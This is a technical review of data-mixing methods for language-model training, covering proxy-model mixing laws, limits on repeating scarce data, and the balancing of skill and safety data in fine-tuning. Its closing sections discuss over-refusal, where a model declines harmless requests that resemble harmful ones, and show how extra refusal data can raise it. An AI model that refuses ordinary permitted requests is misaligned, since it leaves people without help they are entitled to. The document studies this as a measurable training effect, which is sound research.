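The main *Olmix* test used the sequence of five data updates that ended with 64 domains. Chen and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and measured how much average BPB on their 52 tasks improved compared with training on the natural distribution.

| Way of setting the final mixture | Proxy runs in total | Improvement in average BPB |
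|---|---|---|
| Recalculating everything after each update, with the largest swarms | 832 | 12.2% |
| Partial reuse of earlier ratios | 272 | 12.0% |
| Full reuse of earlier ratios | 216 | 11.6% |
| Full reuse with the smallest swarms | 76 | 9.6% |

The best of three mixtures from partial reuse matched the natural distribution's final performance after about 20,000 steps instead of 61,000. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the 272 proxy runs used about a quarter as much compute as one full run of the 1-billion-parameter model. Learning the weights would therefore have saved compute even if only one model of this size were trained. For a larger model, the same proxy runs would be a smaller share of the total compute.

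The gain was smaller when the planned training run was longer. The 12% figure assumes a run of 1 trillion tokens, with no domain repeated more than four times. A domain with 100 billion tokens could then supply up to 40% of the mixture, compared with 6.7% in a run of 6 trillion tokens. When Chen and colleagues set the limits for the longer run, the improvement from recalculating everything fell from 12.2% to 7.0%, because the best mixture had to stay closer to the natural distribution. They tested both mixtures in much shorter runs, so these figures show the effect of the limits, not of longer training.

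### Why both results can be true

A uniform mixture is sometimes a much stronger baseline than the natural distribution. In the Apple study by Shukor and colleagues, switching from the natural distribution to a uniform mixture raised the MMLU score by 5 points, and choosing the mixture with the lowest predicted loss across the domains added only 2 more.

But a uniform mixture would not be an obvious baseline for *Olmix* either, because uniform weights depend on how people divide the data into domains. Before the last update, academic PDFs were one of 44 domains and would have received 2.3% of a uniform mixture. Splitting them into 21 topics would have raised their share to 33% without adding any documents, while their share of the natural distribution would have stayed the same.

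The choice of test matters even more. In the main *Aioli* comparison, each training domain counted equally in the final score, so the uniform mixture already matched the target. A learned mixture could help only by using differences in how quickly the domains improve or how much training on one helps the others.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on arXiv papers, books and GitHub code, then tested them on Stack Exchange, which was not in the training data. The uniform mixture had a perplexity of 39.6. Every learned mixture had a lower one, with reductions ranging from 4.0 points for Aioli to 7.6 for DoGE. In tests on the training domains, DoGE had beaten the uniform mixture only once.

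This is closer to the *Olmix* test, where the tasks are not samples of the training data and some web topics contribute little to them. Learned ratios can help more when some domains are much more useful than others for the target. If every domain counts equally in the target, equal weights are hard to beat.

The two papers also tested different methods. *Aioli* came before OlmixBase, and *Olmix* leaves methods that, like Aioli, change the weights during the final run to future work. So neither paper shows whether Aioli would have done as well on the 64 domains in *Olmix*, or whether OlmixBase would have beaten a uniform mixture of SlimPajama.

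### From proxy models to 1 billion parameters

A learned mixture is useful only if the proxy models rank mixtures in roughly the same order as the final model. To check this, Chen and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models and proxy models of four sizes on the same mixtures. The rank correlation with the 1-billion-parameter models was 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters and about 0.9 for those with 15 million or more.

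If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, proxies with a correlation of 0.9 rank about 86% of random pairs of mixtures correctly, and those with a correlation of 0.73 rank about 77% correctly. Good mixtures are harder to tell apart because their scores are closer together. In one *Olmix* test with 30-million-parameter proxies, the mixture from laws fitted to three groups of tasks scored better than the mixture from a single law for all tasks. At 1 billion parameters, the single-law mixture scored better, with an average BPB of 0.774 compared with 0.777.

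The weak result at 1 million parameters is compatible with RegMix, which reported success with models it labeled "1M". Chen and colleagues looked at the public RegMix code and found that the "1M" model was closer to 15 million parameters. RegMix's reported compute therefore also looks low. By the same rough measure, 512 runs with 15 million parameters and 1 billion tokens each would take about 30% as much compute as its final model, instead of 2%.

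Proxy runs can also be too short. In a second comparison, which kept model size constant, *Aioli* limited Data Mixing Laws to proxy runs one twentieth as long as the final run. With all seven domains, the resulting model had a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 28.1 when the proxy runs were full length and 26.4 for the uniform mixture. DoGE's perplexity rose from 27.4 to 32.3 when its preliminary run was half the normal length.

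### Larger models

Chen and colleagues repeated part of the *Aioli* comparison with 1.4-billion-parameter models. On arXiv and Stack Exchange, Aioli's perplexity was 0.28 points lower than the uniform mixture's, while DoGE's was 0.55 higher. With books added, the differences were 0.40 and 0.92. This matches the pattern from the smaller models, but the larger models were also trained only briefly. The uniform mixture's perplexity on arXiv and Stack Exchange was 15.8, barely better than the 16.5 of a model about one ninth the size. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the pattern holds over the long training runs that large models normally get.

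In the DoReMi study, weights from a 280-million-parameter proxy still improved an 8-billion-parameter model. They worked better than weights from a 1-billion-parameter proxy, so a proxy closer in size to the final model is not always better. However, the baseline was the Pile's default weights. The UtiliMax study tested stronger simple baselines on models of up to 4.1 billion parameters, and one of those baselines, UniMax, came close to the best method.

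These results make it plausible that learned ratios still help above 1 billion parameters, but they don't show how much those ratios improve on the best simple rule. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and its developers used OlmixBase for pretraining. The model's performance shows that the method can be part of a successful project, but not what the model would have achieved with different ratios. Chen and colleagues list tests at larger scales as future work.

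### AutoScale and the changing best mixture

AutoScale, a method from Kang, Sun and colleagues (2025), lets the best mixture depend on the amount of training data. In their survey, Liu and colleagues give its law for the loss on domain j in roughly this form:

Lⱼ = cⱼ + (eⱼ + pⱼD)^(−γⱼ)

D is the total amount of training data, so pⱼD is the amount from domain j. Data from the other domains is equivalent to an amount eⱼ of domain j's data, and cⱼ is the loss that remains however much data the model sees. A larger γⱼ makes the loss fall faster at first and level off sooner.

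Suppose there are two domains, A and B, with γ values of 1 and 0.5, and neither helps with the other. Write x for the amount of data from A and y for the amount from B. The average loss is lowest when one more unit of data from either domain would reduce it equally:

x^(−2) = 0.5 × y^(−1.5)

Combining this with x + y = D gives the best shares for different amounts of data.

| Total data, D | Best share of A | Best share of B |
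|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 52% |
| 100 | 33% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 79% |

A mixture tuned on a small run would therefore give A too much weight in a large one. If both domains had the same γ, the best mixture would be 50% each at every length. How much the mixture needs to change depends on how much the domains' learning curves differ.

The size of this effect on real data is uncertain. The Apple researchers' law that lets the best mixture change with scale predicted losses only slightly better than the version that keeps it fixed. This suggests that the shift may be modest for their data and model sizes, but it could be larger when a run is hundreds of times longer than the tests.

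*Olmix* tested a version of AutoScale's law. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model had a BPB of 0.798, worse than the 0.765 obtained with the log-linear law. Chen and colleagues fitted both laws to proxy runs of a single length and didn't use AutoScale's own procedure, which trains test models of the same size as the final model. Their result is evidence against the shape of AutoScale's law in that setting, but it doesn't test whether the best mixture changes with the amount of data.

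### Lower loss and better answers

Most mixing methods minimise loss because it takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly. Liu and colleagues call loss a surrogate because developers usually care about how well the model performs tasks.

Even average loss and average perplexity can rank mixtures differently. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on code and 4 on books, and a new mixture changes these to 0.8 and 4.1. The average loss falls from 2.5 to 2.45, but the average perplexity rises from 28.7 to 31.3. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so a given change in loss has a larger effect where the loss is already high. A method that minimises average loss could therefore do worse than another method when the two are compared on average perplexity.

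The task results in *Aioli* look more troubling. When Chen and colleagues tested the models trained on all seven domains on eight benchmarks, lower perplexity went with lower average scores (a correlation of 0.53). Data Mixing Laws had the worst perplexity but the best average score, 33.3%, compared with 30.5% for the uniform mixture. It had given no weight to books, C4 or GitHub, which raised its perplexity but apparently did little harm on these benchmarks.

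Nearly all of that difference came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The uniform mixture scored 39.4% on it and Data Mixing Laws 60.8%, while guessing would give about 50%. A weak model can change its score on such a test simply by answering yes more often. Without BoolQ, all seven mixtures average between 29.1% and 29.8%. The models also scored close to chance on several other benchmarks, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether lower loss helps a capable model.

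BPB on correct answers avoids part of this problem. A small model that can't yet choose the right answer may still give it a higher probability after training on a better mixture. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found BPB useful for making decisions with small models and correlated with task performance across model families. But BPB measures the probability a model gives to correct answers, so an 11.6% improvement doesn't mean that the model answers 11.6% more questions correctly.

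Using task scores as the target creates a different risk. Chen and colleagues chose the *Olmix* mixtures to improve performance on the same 52 tasks they used to report the gains. With 64 domains, the method adjusts only 63 independent ratios, far too few to memorise the answers, but it can still favour data that resemble the test questions over data that would help with other tasks.

The mixture chosen by CausalMix, the method for SFT, beat equal weights on the benchmarks used to develop it but did worse than equal weights on others. This shows why the final comparison should include tasks that weren't used to choose the mixture. It doesn't prove that the *Olmix* gains are too high, because the training stage, the number of domains and the method were all different.

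### No common test

According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, the field's main problems include the lack of a standard evaluation and ratios that don't transfer well between datasets, models and objectives. The survey describes uniform and proportional sampling as strong baselines and usual starting points, but says learned mixtures have often beaten them. Both can be true when studies use different data and targets.

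Results for DoGE show how much the experimental setting can matter. In the original study, DoGE's weights beat a uniform mixture of SlimPajama's seven domains. On the same domains, *Aioli* found DoGE 0.95 points behind the uniform mixture, but it used a smaller model and different settings, so it was not an exact replication.

Small choices in a test can also make a method look better than it is. While adapting RegMix's decision trees for *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues noticed that RegMix had used the same set of mixtures to decide when to stop fitting the trees and to measure their accuracy. This tends to overstate accuracy, because the stopping point is chosen to suit those mixtures. *Olmix* does not use the test set to decide when to stop.

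Several comparisons from 2026 come from papers that propose a new method, so the researchers had an interest in showing that their own method was better. In the OP-Mix paper, Hu and colleagues report that Olmix beat the natural distribution by only about 1% on perplexity, in a setting with five domains. In one CausalMix test, equal weights beat RegMix's mixture on code and mathematics. These results are still a reason for caution about large claimed gains.

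### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would give every method the same data and the same total compute, including the compute for finding the weights. If a swarm costs a quarter as much as the final run, the model with the simple mixture should train for 25% longer. The researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the datasets, their division into domains, and the maximum number of repetitions. Set aside a group of tasks that nobody uses to choose a mixture.
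2. Prepare five mixtures: the natural distribution, UniMax, one set by experts, one from OlmixBase, and one that Aioli or OP-Mix adjusts during training.
3. Train 1-billion-parameter models on each, several times with different random seeds, to measure how much results vary by chance.
4. Repeat the comparison with at least 7 billion parameters and a proportionally longer run.
5. At the larger size, also train on several mixtures close to the one the proxies chose, to see whether the best ratios have moved.
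6. Repeat the test with a second way of dividing the data.

UniMax is the most important baseline, because it keeps the balance of a uniform mixture without repeating small domains too often. If OlmixBase beat it on the reserved tasks at both model sizes, by more than the variation between seeds, the case for learning ratios would be strong. If the lead disappeared at 7 billion parameters, that would suggest the learned ratios don't transfer well to larger models. If a nearby mixture did better at that size, that would support AutoScale's assumption that the best ratios change with scale.

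Compute is the main obstacle. At 100 tokens per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 700 billion tokens and 49 times as much compute as a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Training on five mixtures with three seeds each would take as much compute as 735 of the smaller runs, not counting tests of nearby mixtures. A smaller experiment could train only on the UniMax and OlmixBase mixtures at the larger size, with two seeds each, using as much compute as 196 of the smaller runs.

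## Whether the share of a dataset or its absolute amount matters

Most mixing methods describe a training run only by its mixture weights. A mixing law given a 10% share of code predicts the same benefit however many times the run repeats the code. This is reasonable until the run uses up its fresh text. But at a 10% share, a run of 100 billion tokens goes through a 10-billion-token dataset once, a run of 1 trillion goes through it 10 times, and a run of 6 trillion goes through it 60 times.

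A scarce dataset needs a large enough share of the mixture for the model to learn the subject, but a larger share also means repeating the same examples more often. The model learns less from each pass and eventually overfits, meaning its loss on new text from the same domain starts to rise.

The usual rule of thumb for repeating data comes from a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. They found that up to about four passes over a dataset were nearly as good as fresh data, that further passes helped noticeably up to about 16, and that the gains ended at about 40. However, they repeated the whole training set, while in a mixture only the scarce dataset has to repeat and the text from other domains can still be new.

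### Apple's study of more than 2,000 training runs

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rule holds for mixtures. In their main experiments, they limited German text to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, mixed it with English web pages that never repeated, and varied the German share. The models had 101 to 805 million parameters and trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. They ran similar tests with French, Swahili, mathematics, Wikipedia, scientific papers and high-quality web pages. They measured the loss on new text of the scarce kind, except for the high-quality pages, where they measured it on the examples that had trained the quality classifier, the program that ranked the pages.

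The same share could be safe or harmful depending on how much German text was available. Overfitting depended on how many times that text was repeated, whichever combination of share, dataset size and run length produced the repetition. The best number of repetitions rose with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20, well above the usual limit of four. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the fresh English text, which delays overfitting.

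With 50 million tokens of German available, the best share of German in the training mix was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter model. If these shares apply to the full runs of about 10 billion and 54 billion tokens, the best amount was nearly the same for both models, at roughly 1 billion German tokens, or about 20 passes over the German data.

Their scaling law counts repeated tokens at a discount. If a dataset has N tokens and the run makes r passes over it, its effective size is

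N × [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

The constant r₁ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If r₁ is 10, four passes are worth 3.6 passes over fresh data, 16 passes are worth 8.8, and no number of passes is worth more than 11. The total effective data for a run of R tokens, with a share h from the scarce dataset, is

D = (1 − h)R + τ × (effective size of the scarce dataset)

Here τ is the value of a fresh token from the scarce dataset relative to a token of ordinary text. For a fixed model size, the predicted loss is

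L = E + A/D^α + γh

The last term is a penalty on the scarce dataset's share. Without it, the best number of passes would be 1 + r₁ ln τ, provided the run is long enough to reach it. At that point, one more repeated token is worth as much as the ordinary token it replaces. With r₁ = 10 and τ = 5, this gives about 17 passes for any dataset size or run length. A dataset of 10 billion tokens would then get 17% of a 1-trillion-token run but only 1.7% of a 10-trillion-token run. The penalty lowers the best number of passes by an amount that depends on both the dataset's size and the run's length.

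Sedova and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the first half of training and predicting the second half. It explained 95% of the variation in German loss, compared with 78% for a version that counts repeated tokens as new. In calculating these figures, they gave more weight to runs with heavy repetition. The advantage was smaller when they predicted the largest model's loss from smaller models, where the law explained 65% of the variation and the other version explained 59%.

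They also checked the shares that the law recommended. In the median case, the best share would have reached the same loss with 26% fewer tokens than the recommended share. For the version of the law that ignores repetition, the figure was 88%. Accounting for repetition therefore makes the recommendations much better, but following them can still waste a lot of compute.

The researchers also used the law to set the number of passes separately for two scarce datasets in the same mixture, which gave 35 passes over Wikipedia and 17 over scientific papers. This mixture did better than the best one they found by searching over mixtures in which the two datasets' shares were proportional to their sizes.

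### Why the best number of passes varies

Small test runs can be misleading because they repeat scarce data less than the full run will. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed web pages with 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. When they trained a 1.17-billion-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% Wikipedia, or about five passes over the articles. In a run one sixteenth as long, the best mixture was all Wikipedia, because that meant only two passes, compared with 32 in the full run.

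They address this by shrinking the datasets in proportion to the run. With one sixteenth of the articles and one sixteenth of the training tokens, each share gives the same number of passes over the articles as in the full run. Predictions from tests at this length came within 10 percentage points of the best share, compared with 85 points when the dataset kept its full size. Testing several run lengths without shrinking the datasets eventually gave a better prediction for this model, but three lengths used 44% as many tokens as the full run and four used 94%.

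Shrinking the datasets failed for a model with 30 million parameters. In a full-length training run, this model did best with about 24 passes over the articles, and one sixteenth of the articles gave it too little distinct text. OlmixBase's proxy models are the same size, so shrinking the datasets may not work well for them either.

In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) kept the scarce dataset's share at 80% and changed the length of the run, so any difference between runs comes from the amount of training. The scarce dataset was 100 million tokens from Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text. A 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes than with 8, but a 520-million-parameter model did better with 8. The larger model's loss was 0.52 lower with 8 passes than with 16, averaged over six pairs of runs,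 even though it trained on half as many tokens. Six new pairs gave almost the same difference, and four passes were worse than eight.

The table compares these results with the one from Apple.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Scarce data | Run length (tokens) | Best share | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues | 539 million | 50 million tokens of German | About 54 billion | 1.9% | About 20 |
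| Zhou and colleagues | 1.17 billion | 117 million tokens of Wikipedia | 3.7 billion | 15% | About 5 |
| Wang and Kanamori | 520 million | 100 million tokens of mathematics | 1 billion | 80% (fixed) | 8 |

The Apple runs had by far the most fresh text and tolerated the most repetition, which fits the researchers' explanation. But fresh text can't be the only factor, because Wang and Kanamori's model had much less of it than Zhou and colleagues' model but did best with more passes. The models also differed in size, data and training settings.

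A limit on repeating data that suits one way of training may be too strict for another. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added an overfitting penalty to a scaling law. They found that strong weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small during training, reduced the penalty's coefficient by about 70%.

### Capping repetition in a mixing method

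OlmixBase handles repetition with a hard limit. When Chen and colleagues solve for the best mixture, they require every domain to satisfy

pᵢ ≤ k × Nᵢ / R

where k is the highest repetition factor they allow. Suppose the developer in the earlier example with web pages and code has 10 billion tokens of code, plans a run of 100 billion tokens and allows four passes. Code then can't exceed 4 × 10/100, or 40%, even though the fitted laws put the best share at 63%. The predicted average error falls steadily up to 63%, so the best permitted share is exactly 40%.

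| Run length (billions of tokens) | Highest share of code allowed | Share chosen | Predicted average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 63% | 1.085 |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 1.100 |
| 200 | 20% | 20% | 1.140 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 4% | 1.193 |

The predicted error rises with run length because the formula accounts for the falling share of code but has no term for the number of training tokens, so it leaves out the benefit of training for longer. At 1 trillion tokens, the fitted laws no longer affect the share of code, and the developer could improve the mixture more by finding new code than by refining the laws.

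Chen and colleagues tested three ways of enforcing a limit of four passes. When they restricted only the proxy models' mixtures, the method still produced a final mixture that repeated one domain five times, and the resulting 1-billion-parameter model had an average BPB of 0.775. Restricting both the proxy mixtures and the final mixture kept within the limit but gave a worse BPB of 0.786. Restricting only the final mixture gave the best BPB, 0.765. Chen and colleagues suggest that restricted proxy runs cover too few of the possible mixtures.

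The four-pass limit is crude. OlmixBase's proxy models train on 3 billion tokens, so they never exhaust a domain larger than that. Under the fitted laws, a fourth pass is therefore worth as much as the first, and the limit then rules out a fifth. Apple's law instead reduces the value of each further pass gradually, but it has more constants to fit.

The choice of k also remains a judgement. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues allowed roughly four to seven passes. The Apple results from Sedova and colleagues suggest that this limit may be stricter than necessary for learning a scarce domain, but they measured only the loss on the target text and tested no model larger than 805 million parameters. Developers who also care about other domains, or who train much larger models, have reason to be more careful.

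### Repeating the best documents more often

A limit for a whole domain applies equally to its good and bad documents. Developers can instead keep only the best documents and repeat them, or accept weaker documents and repeat the data less. Sedova and colleagues compared these options using web pages ranked by quality. The top 1% contained 26 million tokens. After 30 billion training tokens, the top 10% gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%. The top 5% had been best up to about 5 billion tokens, so the best quality threshold depends on how long the model trains.

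Olmo 3's quality-aware upsampling avoids a single threshold. Ettinger and colleagues applied it to each web topic separately:

1. Rank the topic's documents by quality and discard the bottom 40%.
2. Divide the number of tokens that the mixing method wants from the topic by the number available. This gives the average number of passes.
3. Find a rising curve with that average that repeats the top 5% of the documents no more than seven times.
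4. Use the curve to set the number of passes for each quality band.

If x is a document's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the curve above the cut-off is

f(x) = C(x − 0.4)^s × e^(λ(x − 0.4))

The constants C, s and λ control the curve's height and shape, and the area under the curve equals the average number of passes over the topic. If a topic has 100 billion tokens and the mixture needs 150 billion, the average is 1.5 passes. If 40 billion of the topic's tokens are discarded, the remaining 60 billion must supply all 150 billion, which takes an average of 2.5 passes. The best documents are repeated more than that and the weaker ones less.

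Ettinger and colleagues compared upsampling with ordinary filtering, using 1-billion-parameter models and 100 billion training tokens. The filters kept the top 50%, 30%, 10% or 5% of the data, which meant between 1.1 and 11.1 passes over the data kept. The lowest bits per byte from any filter was 1.031 for question answering, 0.843 for mathematics and 0.880 for code, compared with 1.000, 0.740 and 0.719 for upsampling.

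They then tested how to combine upsampling with mixing. Mixing alone changes the shares of topics but not the quality within each topic, while upsampling alone changes only the quality within topics. A simple combination averages the number of tokens that the two methods would take from each topic and quality band.

| Method | Code (BPB) | Mathematics (BPB) | Question answering (BPB) |
|---|---|---|---|
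| Mixing alone | 0.872 | 0.778 | 1.005 |
| Upsampling alone | 0.809 | 0.821 | 1.022 |
| Both, combined by arithmetic mean | 0.828 | 0.792 | 1.004 |
| Both, combined by geometric mean | 0.813 | 0.782 | 1.004 |
| Both, with a separate curve for each topic (Olmo 3) | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.993 |

The separate curves gave the best result in all three groups. At least for models of this size, choosing topics and choosing documents within them each gave improvements that the other did not.

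### Shares below a threshold

Limits on repetition prevent a dataset's share from being too large. Gu, Lyu and colleagues found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) that a share can also be so small that the model learns almost nothing from the dataset. They mixed web pages with artificial biographies, each containing five random facts such as a birth date and an employer, and tested whether the models could recall them.

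A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on four times as many biographies recalled almost nothing at 30% but 80% of the facts at 40%. With the mixture fixed, recall also stayed near zero until the model reached a certain size, and then rose quickly.

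Longer training didn't solve the problem. Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on 512 billion tokens, 20% of them from biographies. It saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing, so a large absolute amount was not enough for it to learn these facts.

They explain this by the limited amount of information a model can store. Training reduces the total loss most when the model's capacity goes to the patterns that lower it most. Let p be the share of biographies, f the frequency of one fact within them, and M the model's capacity. If the loss on web pages falls with capacity as A/M^α, storing the fact is worthwhile only when

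p × f > (1 − p) × αA / M^(α + 1)

The left side is the benefit of using a little more capacity for the fact, and the right side is the benefit of using it for web pages. More training steps change neither side. A larger model gains less from storing more about web pages, so it can learn rarer facts. In a separate experiment, the frequency needed to learn a fact was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, close to the predicted exponent of 1.28. Doubling a model's size would therefore cut the required frequency by a factor of about 2.2.

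The formula also implies that removing some biographies can help, because the model then sees each remaining one more often. With all 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy was near zero at shares of up to 30%. Keeping a random half raised accuracy to 37%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero. Rewriting facts in a shorter form had a similar effect. With real Wikipedia biographies at a 10% share, adding compact summaries equal to 30% of the original text increased the number of facts learned about 20-fold.

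Some kinds of data behave differently. Research from 2025 found that the effect of harmful documents in training data depended on their number, not their share. Gu and colleagues also expect thresholds to be less visible in varied datasets, where some material is easier to learn than the rest. That may be why Apple's models could benefit from a 1.9% share of German. Common words and grammar recur throughout the text, while a person's birth date appears only in that person's biography.

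Thresholds are a particular problem for methods that rely on small proxy models. If a proxy is too small to learn a set of facts, its results will show no benefit from the dataset that contains them, even if the full-size model would learn them easily. The log-linear law can't represent a sudden jump, so more proxy runs of the same size would not reveal the benefit.

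## How skills and safety data are balanced

SFT datasets are small compared with pretraining data, so adding examples of one skill leaves less room for others. About half of Tulu 3's SFT data is mathematics, and the rest covers general chat, factual knowledge, code, precise instruction following and safety. In *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and Xing (2025) argue that mixing methods built for pretraining don't carry over easily to SFT. The model has already learned from other data, so ratios that suit a small proxy model may not suit a larger model with different earlier training.

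### A formula for fine-tuning

Their method predicts the loss on each domain from the number of tokens, not just the shares. If a run uses N tokens in total and Nᵢ of them come from domain i, the predicted loss is

Lᵢ = Eᵢ + Cᵢ × (Nᵢ + kᵢ × (N − Nᵢ)^αᵢ)^(−βᵢ)

The large bracket is the effective amount of data for the domain. It adds the domain's own tokens to the tokens from all other domains, which kᵢ and αᵢ convert to an equivalent amount of the domain's data. Eᵢ is the loss that no amount of data removes, and βᵢ sets how fast the remaining loss falls as effective data grows. For instruction following, Li and colleagues fitted a β of 0.051, so doubling the effective data removes about 3.5% of the reducible loss.

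They find the weights in four steps:

1. Train a model on a small sample of equal size from every domain.
2. For each domain, train again with a third, half, twice and three times its sample, leaving the other samples unchanged.
3. Fit the five constants for each domain to the five losses measured on it.
4. Find the weights that minimise the sum of the predicted losses for the planned number of tokens.

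Three domains require 13 short runs. The fit uses five losses to find five constants, so it has no spare measurements. The amount of other data is also the same in all five runs, so k and α can't be determined separately. With the constants for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 1.32 million tokens of mathematics and code count as only about 340 tokens of instruction data. The formula's term for interaction between domains has almost no effect in this case.

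The weights still worked well, with perplexity averaging 0.66% higher than with the best mixture from a grid search. Li and colleagues searched 21 mixtures of instruction following, mathematics and code, using four models and budgets of 5 million, 20 million and 200 million tokens. They also report that the best weights depend on the budget, though with the constants for the 3-billion-parameter model, the shares change by less than one percentage point between 5 million and 200 million tokens.

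A harder test used Tulu 3's data, with safety as one of six domains. The table compares the method's weights with the original proportions and two equal splits. The average covers six benchmark scores, two of which the table also lists separately.

| Model and score | Original | Equal tokens | Equal examples | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average | 50.1 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
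| Llama 3.1 8B, precise instructions | 54.5 | 51.9 | 42.7 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 43.9 | 41.4 | 43.9 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, average | 61.1 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, precise instructions | 65.3 | 46.7 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, safety | 47.4 | 49.0 | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, average | 64.4 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, precise instructions | 57.7 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 61.3 |
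| Qwen2.5 32B, safety | 53.5 | 56.4 | 54.3 | 56.1 |

The optimised weights scored 0.3 and 0.2 points higher than the best simple rule on the Llama models and 0.5 points lower on Qwen. However, the best simple rule differed for each model, so a developer would not have known which to choose.

The Llama models probably got worse at following precise instructions because the training data for this domain was repeated. The method gave the domain more weight than the original mixture did, so the researchers had to repeat its examples many times to fill the larger share. The formula counts a repeated token as a new one.

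Lower validation loss also didn't always lead to better benchmark scores. On Orca, a collection whose domains are older datasets rather than skills, the mixture weights with the lowest loss gave no clear advantage.

### FastMix

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, replace the set of short runs with a single proxy model. They rely on the fact that sampling a domain twice as often has the same average effect on the training loss as sampling it at the normal rate and doubling its loss. A sampling rate is hard to adjust by gradient descent, but a multiplier on the loss is easy. The method alternates between two updates:

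1. Train the proxy model for some steps on equal samples from every domain, multiplying each domain's loss by its current weight.
2. Measure the loss on a validation set and adjust the weights in the direction that lowers it.

In the second update, each domain's signal is the inner product of its gradient and the validation gradient. DoGE uses the same signal when it has a separate target. Suppose the validation set is mathematics and its gradient is (2, 1). A mathematics domain with gradient (1, 1) gets a signal of 3 and gains weight, while a dialogue domain with gradient (−1, 1) gets −1 and loses weight. FastMix also adds a small penalty on concentrated weights and includes some of the training loss in the target.

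In the SFT experiment, Tan and colleagues mixed data from eight domains, including mathematics, code, dialogue and science. They searched for a mixture with a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy model, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture they found. The search took 2.2 GPU hours, compared with 115.9 for RegMix and 117.4 for CLIMB. The final model averaged 65.4 on four benchmarks, 5.5 points higher than with CLIMB's mixture.

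FastMix saves compute mostly by training fewer proxy models. Tan and colleagues cut RegMix from its usual 512 proxies to 64 because they lacked the resources for more. Each proxy took about 1.8 GPU hours, slightly less than FastMix's single run. Using 64 proxies takes less compute than standard RegMix, but may also produce a worse mixture.

The paper reports that in industrial use, proxies with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters often gave noisy ratios, as did RegMix at that size. The penalty on concentrated weights helped on clean academic datasets but did little on industrial data. A strict limit on repetition worked better there, such as capping each source at three times its original size. The method also needs a target that changes smoothly, so developers have to replace accuracy with the loss on correct answers.

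### When the target is only skill

The target in that experiment was performance on two mathematics benchmarks. FastMix's mixture also did well on code and science questions, but the experiment did not measure safety. If a developer added refusals of harmful requests as a ninth domain, that domain would gain weight only if training on it helped with mathematics. In the example above, a refusal domain with gradient (−1, 2) would have a signal of zero. Since the weights must sum to one, its weight would shrink as the weight on mathematics grew.

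Data Mixing Optimization avoids this problem by giving the loss on safety data the same weight as the loss on each of the other five domains. But a low loss on held-out refusals shows only that the model predicts refusals like those in the dataset. The safety score in the table is also limited, because it averages a test of toxic text and a test of truthfulness, and neither measures how often a model helps with a dangerous request or refuses a harmless one.

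The last of these failures is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a computer process. Researchers usually measure over-refusal alongside the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate can't be interpreted on its own.

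More safety data can increase over-refusal. Suppose, for example, that a model can tell only whether a request contains the word "kill". Its training data have 20 harmless requests with that word, all answered, and 80 harmful ones, all refused. The model minimises its training loss by refusing 80% of requests that contain the word, whether harmful or harmless. If the developer raises the number of refusals to 380 and keeps the 20 answered requests, the refusal rate that minimises loss rises to 95%.

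Real models also use the rest of the sentence, so the effect is weaker, but extra refusals still make refusal more likely when the wording is ambiguous. Adding harmless requests with similar wording and ordinary answers counteracts this. With 380 examples of each kind, the best refusal rate based on the word alone would be 50%, and training would strongly favor learning what separates the two groups. The effect of safety data therefore depends on both its share of the mixture and the contents of the rest.

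### DataRx

Fine-tuning on an ordinary task can weaken refusals a model learned earlier, even if the task data contain nothing harmful. A common remedy is to mix in safety examples. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, code and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, drawing from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis.

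The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests. Lower is better.

| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Random examples from BeaverTails | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| Random examples from Aegis | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| DataRx selection from BeaverTails | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
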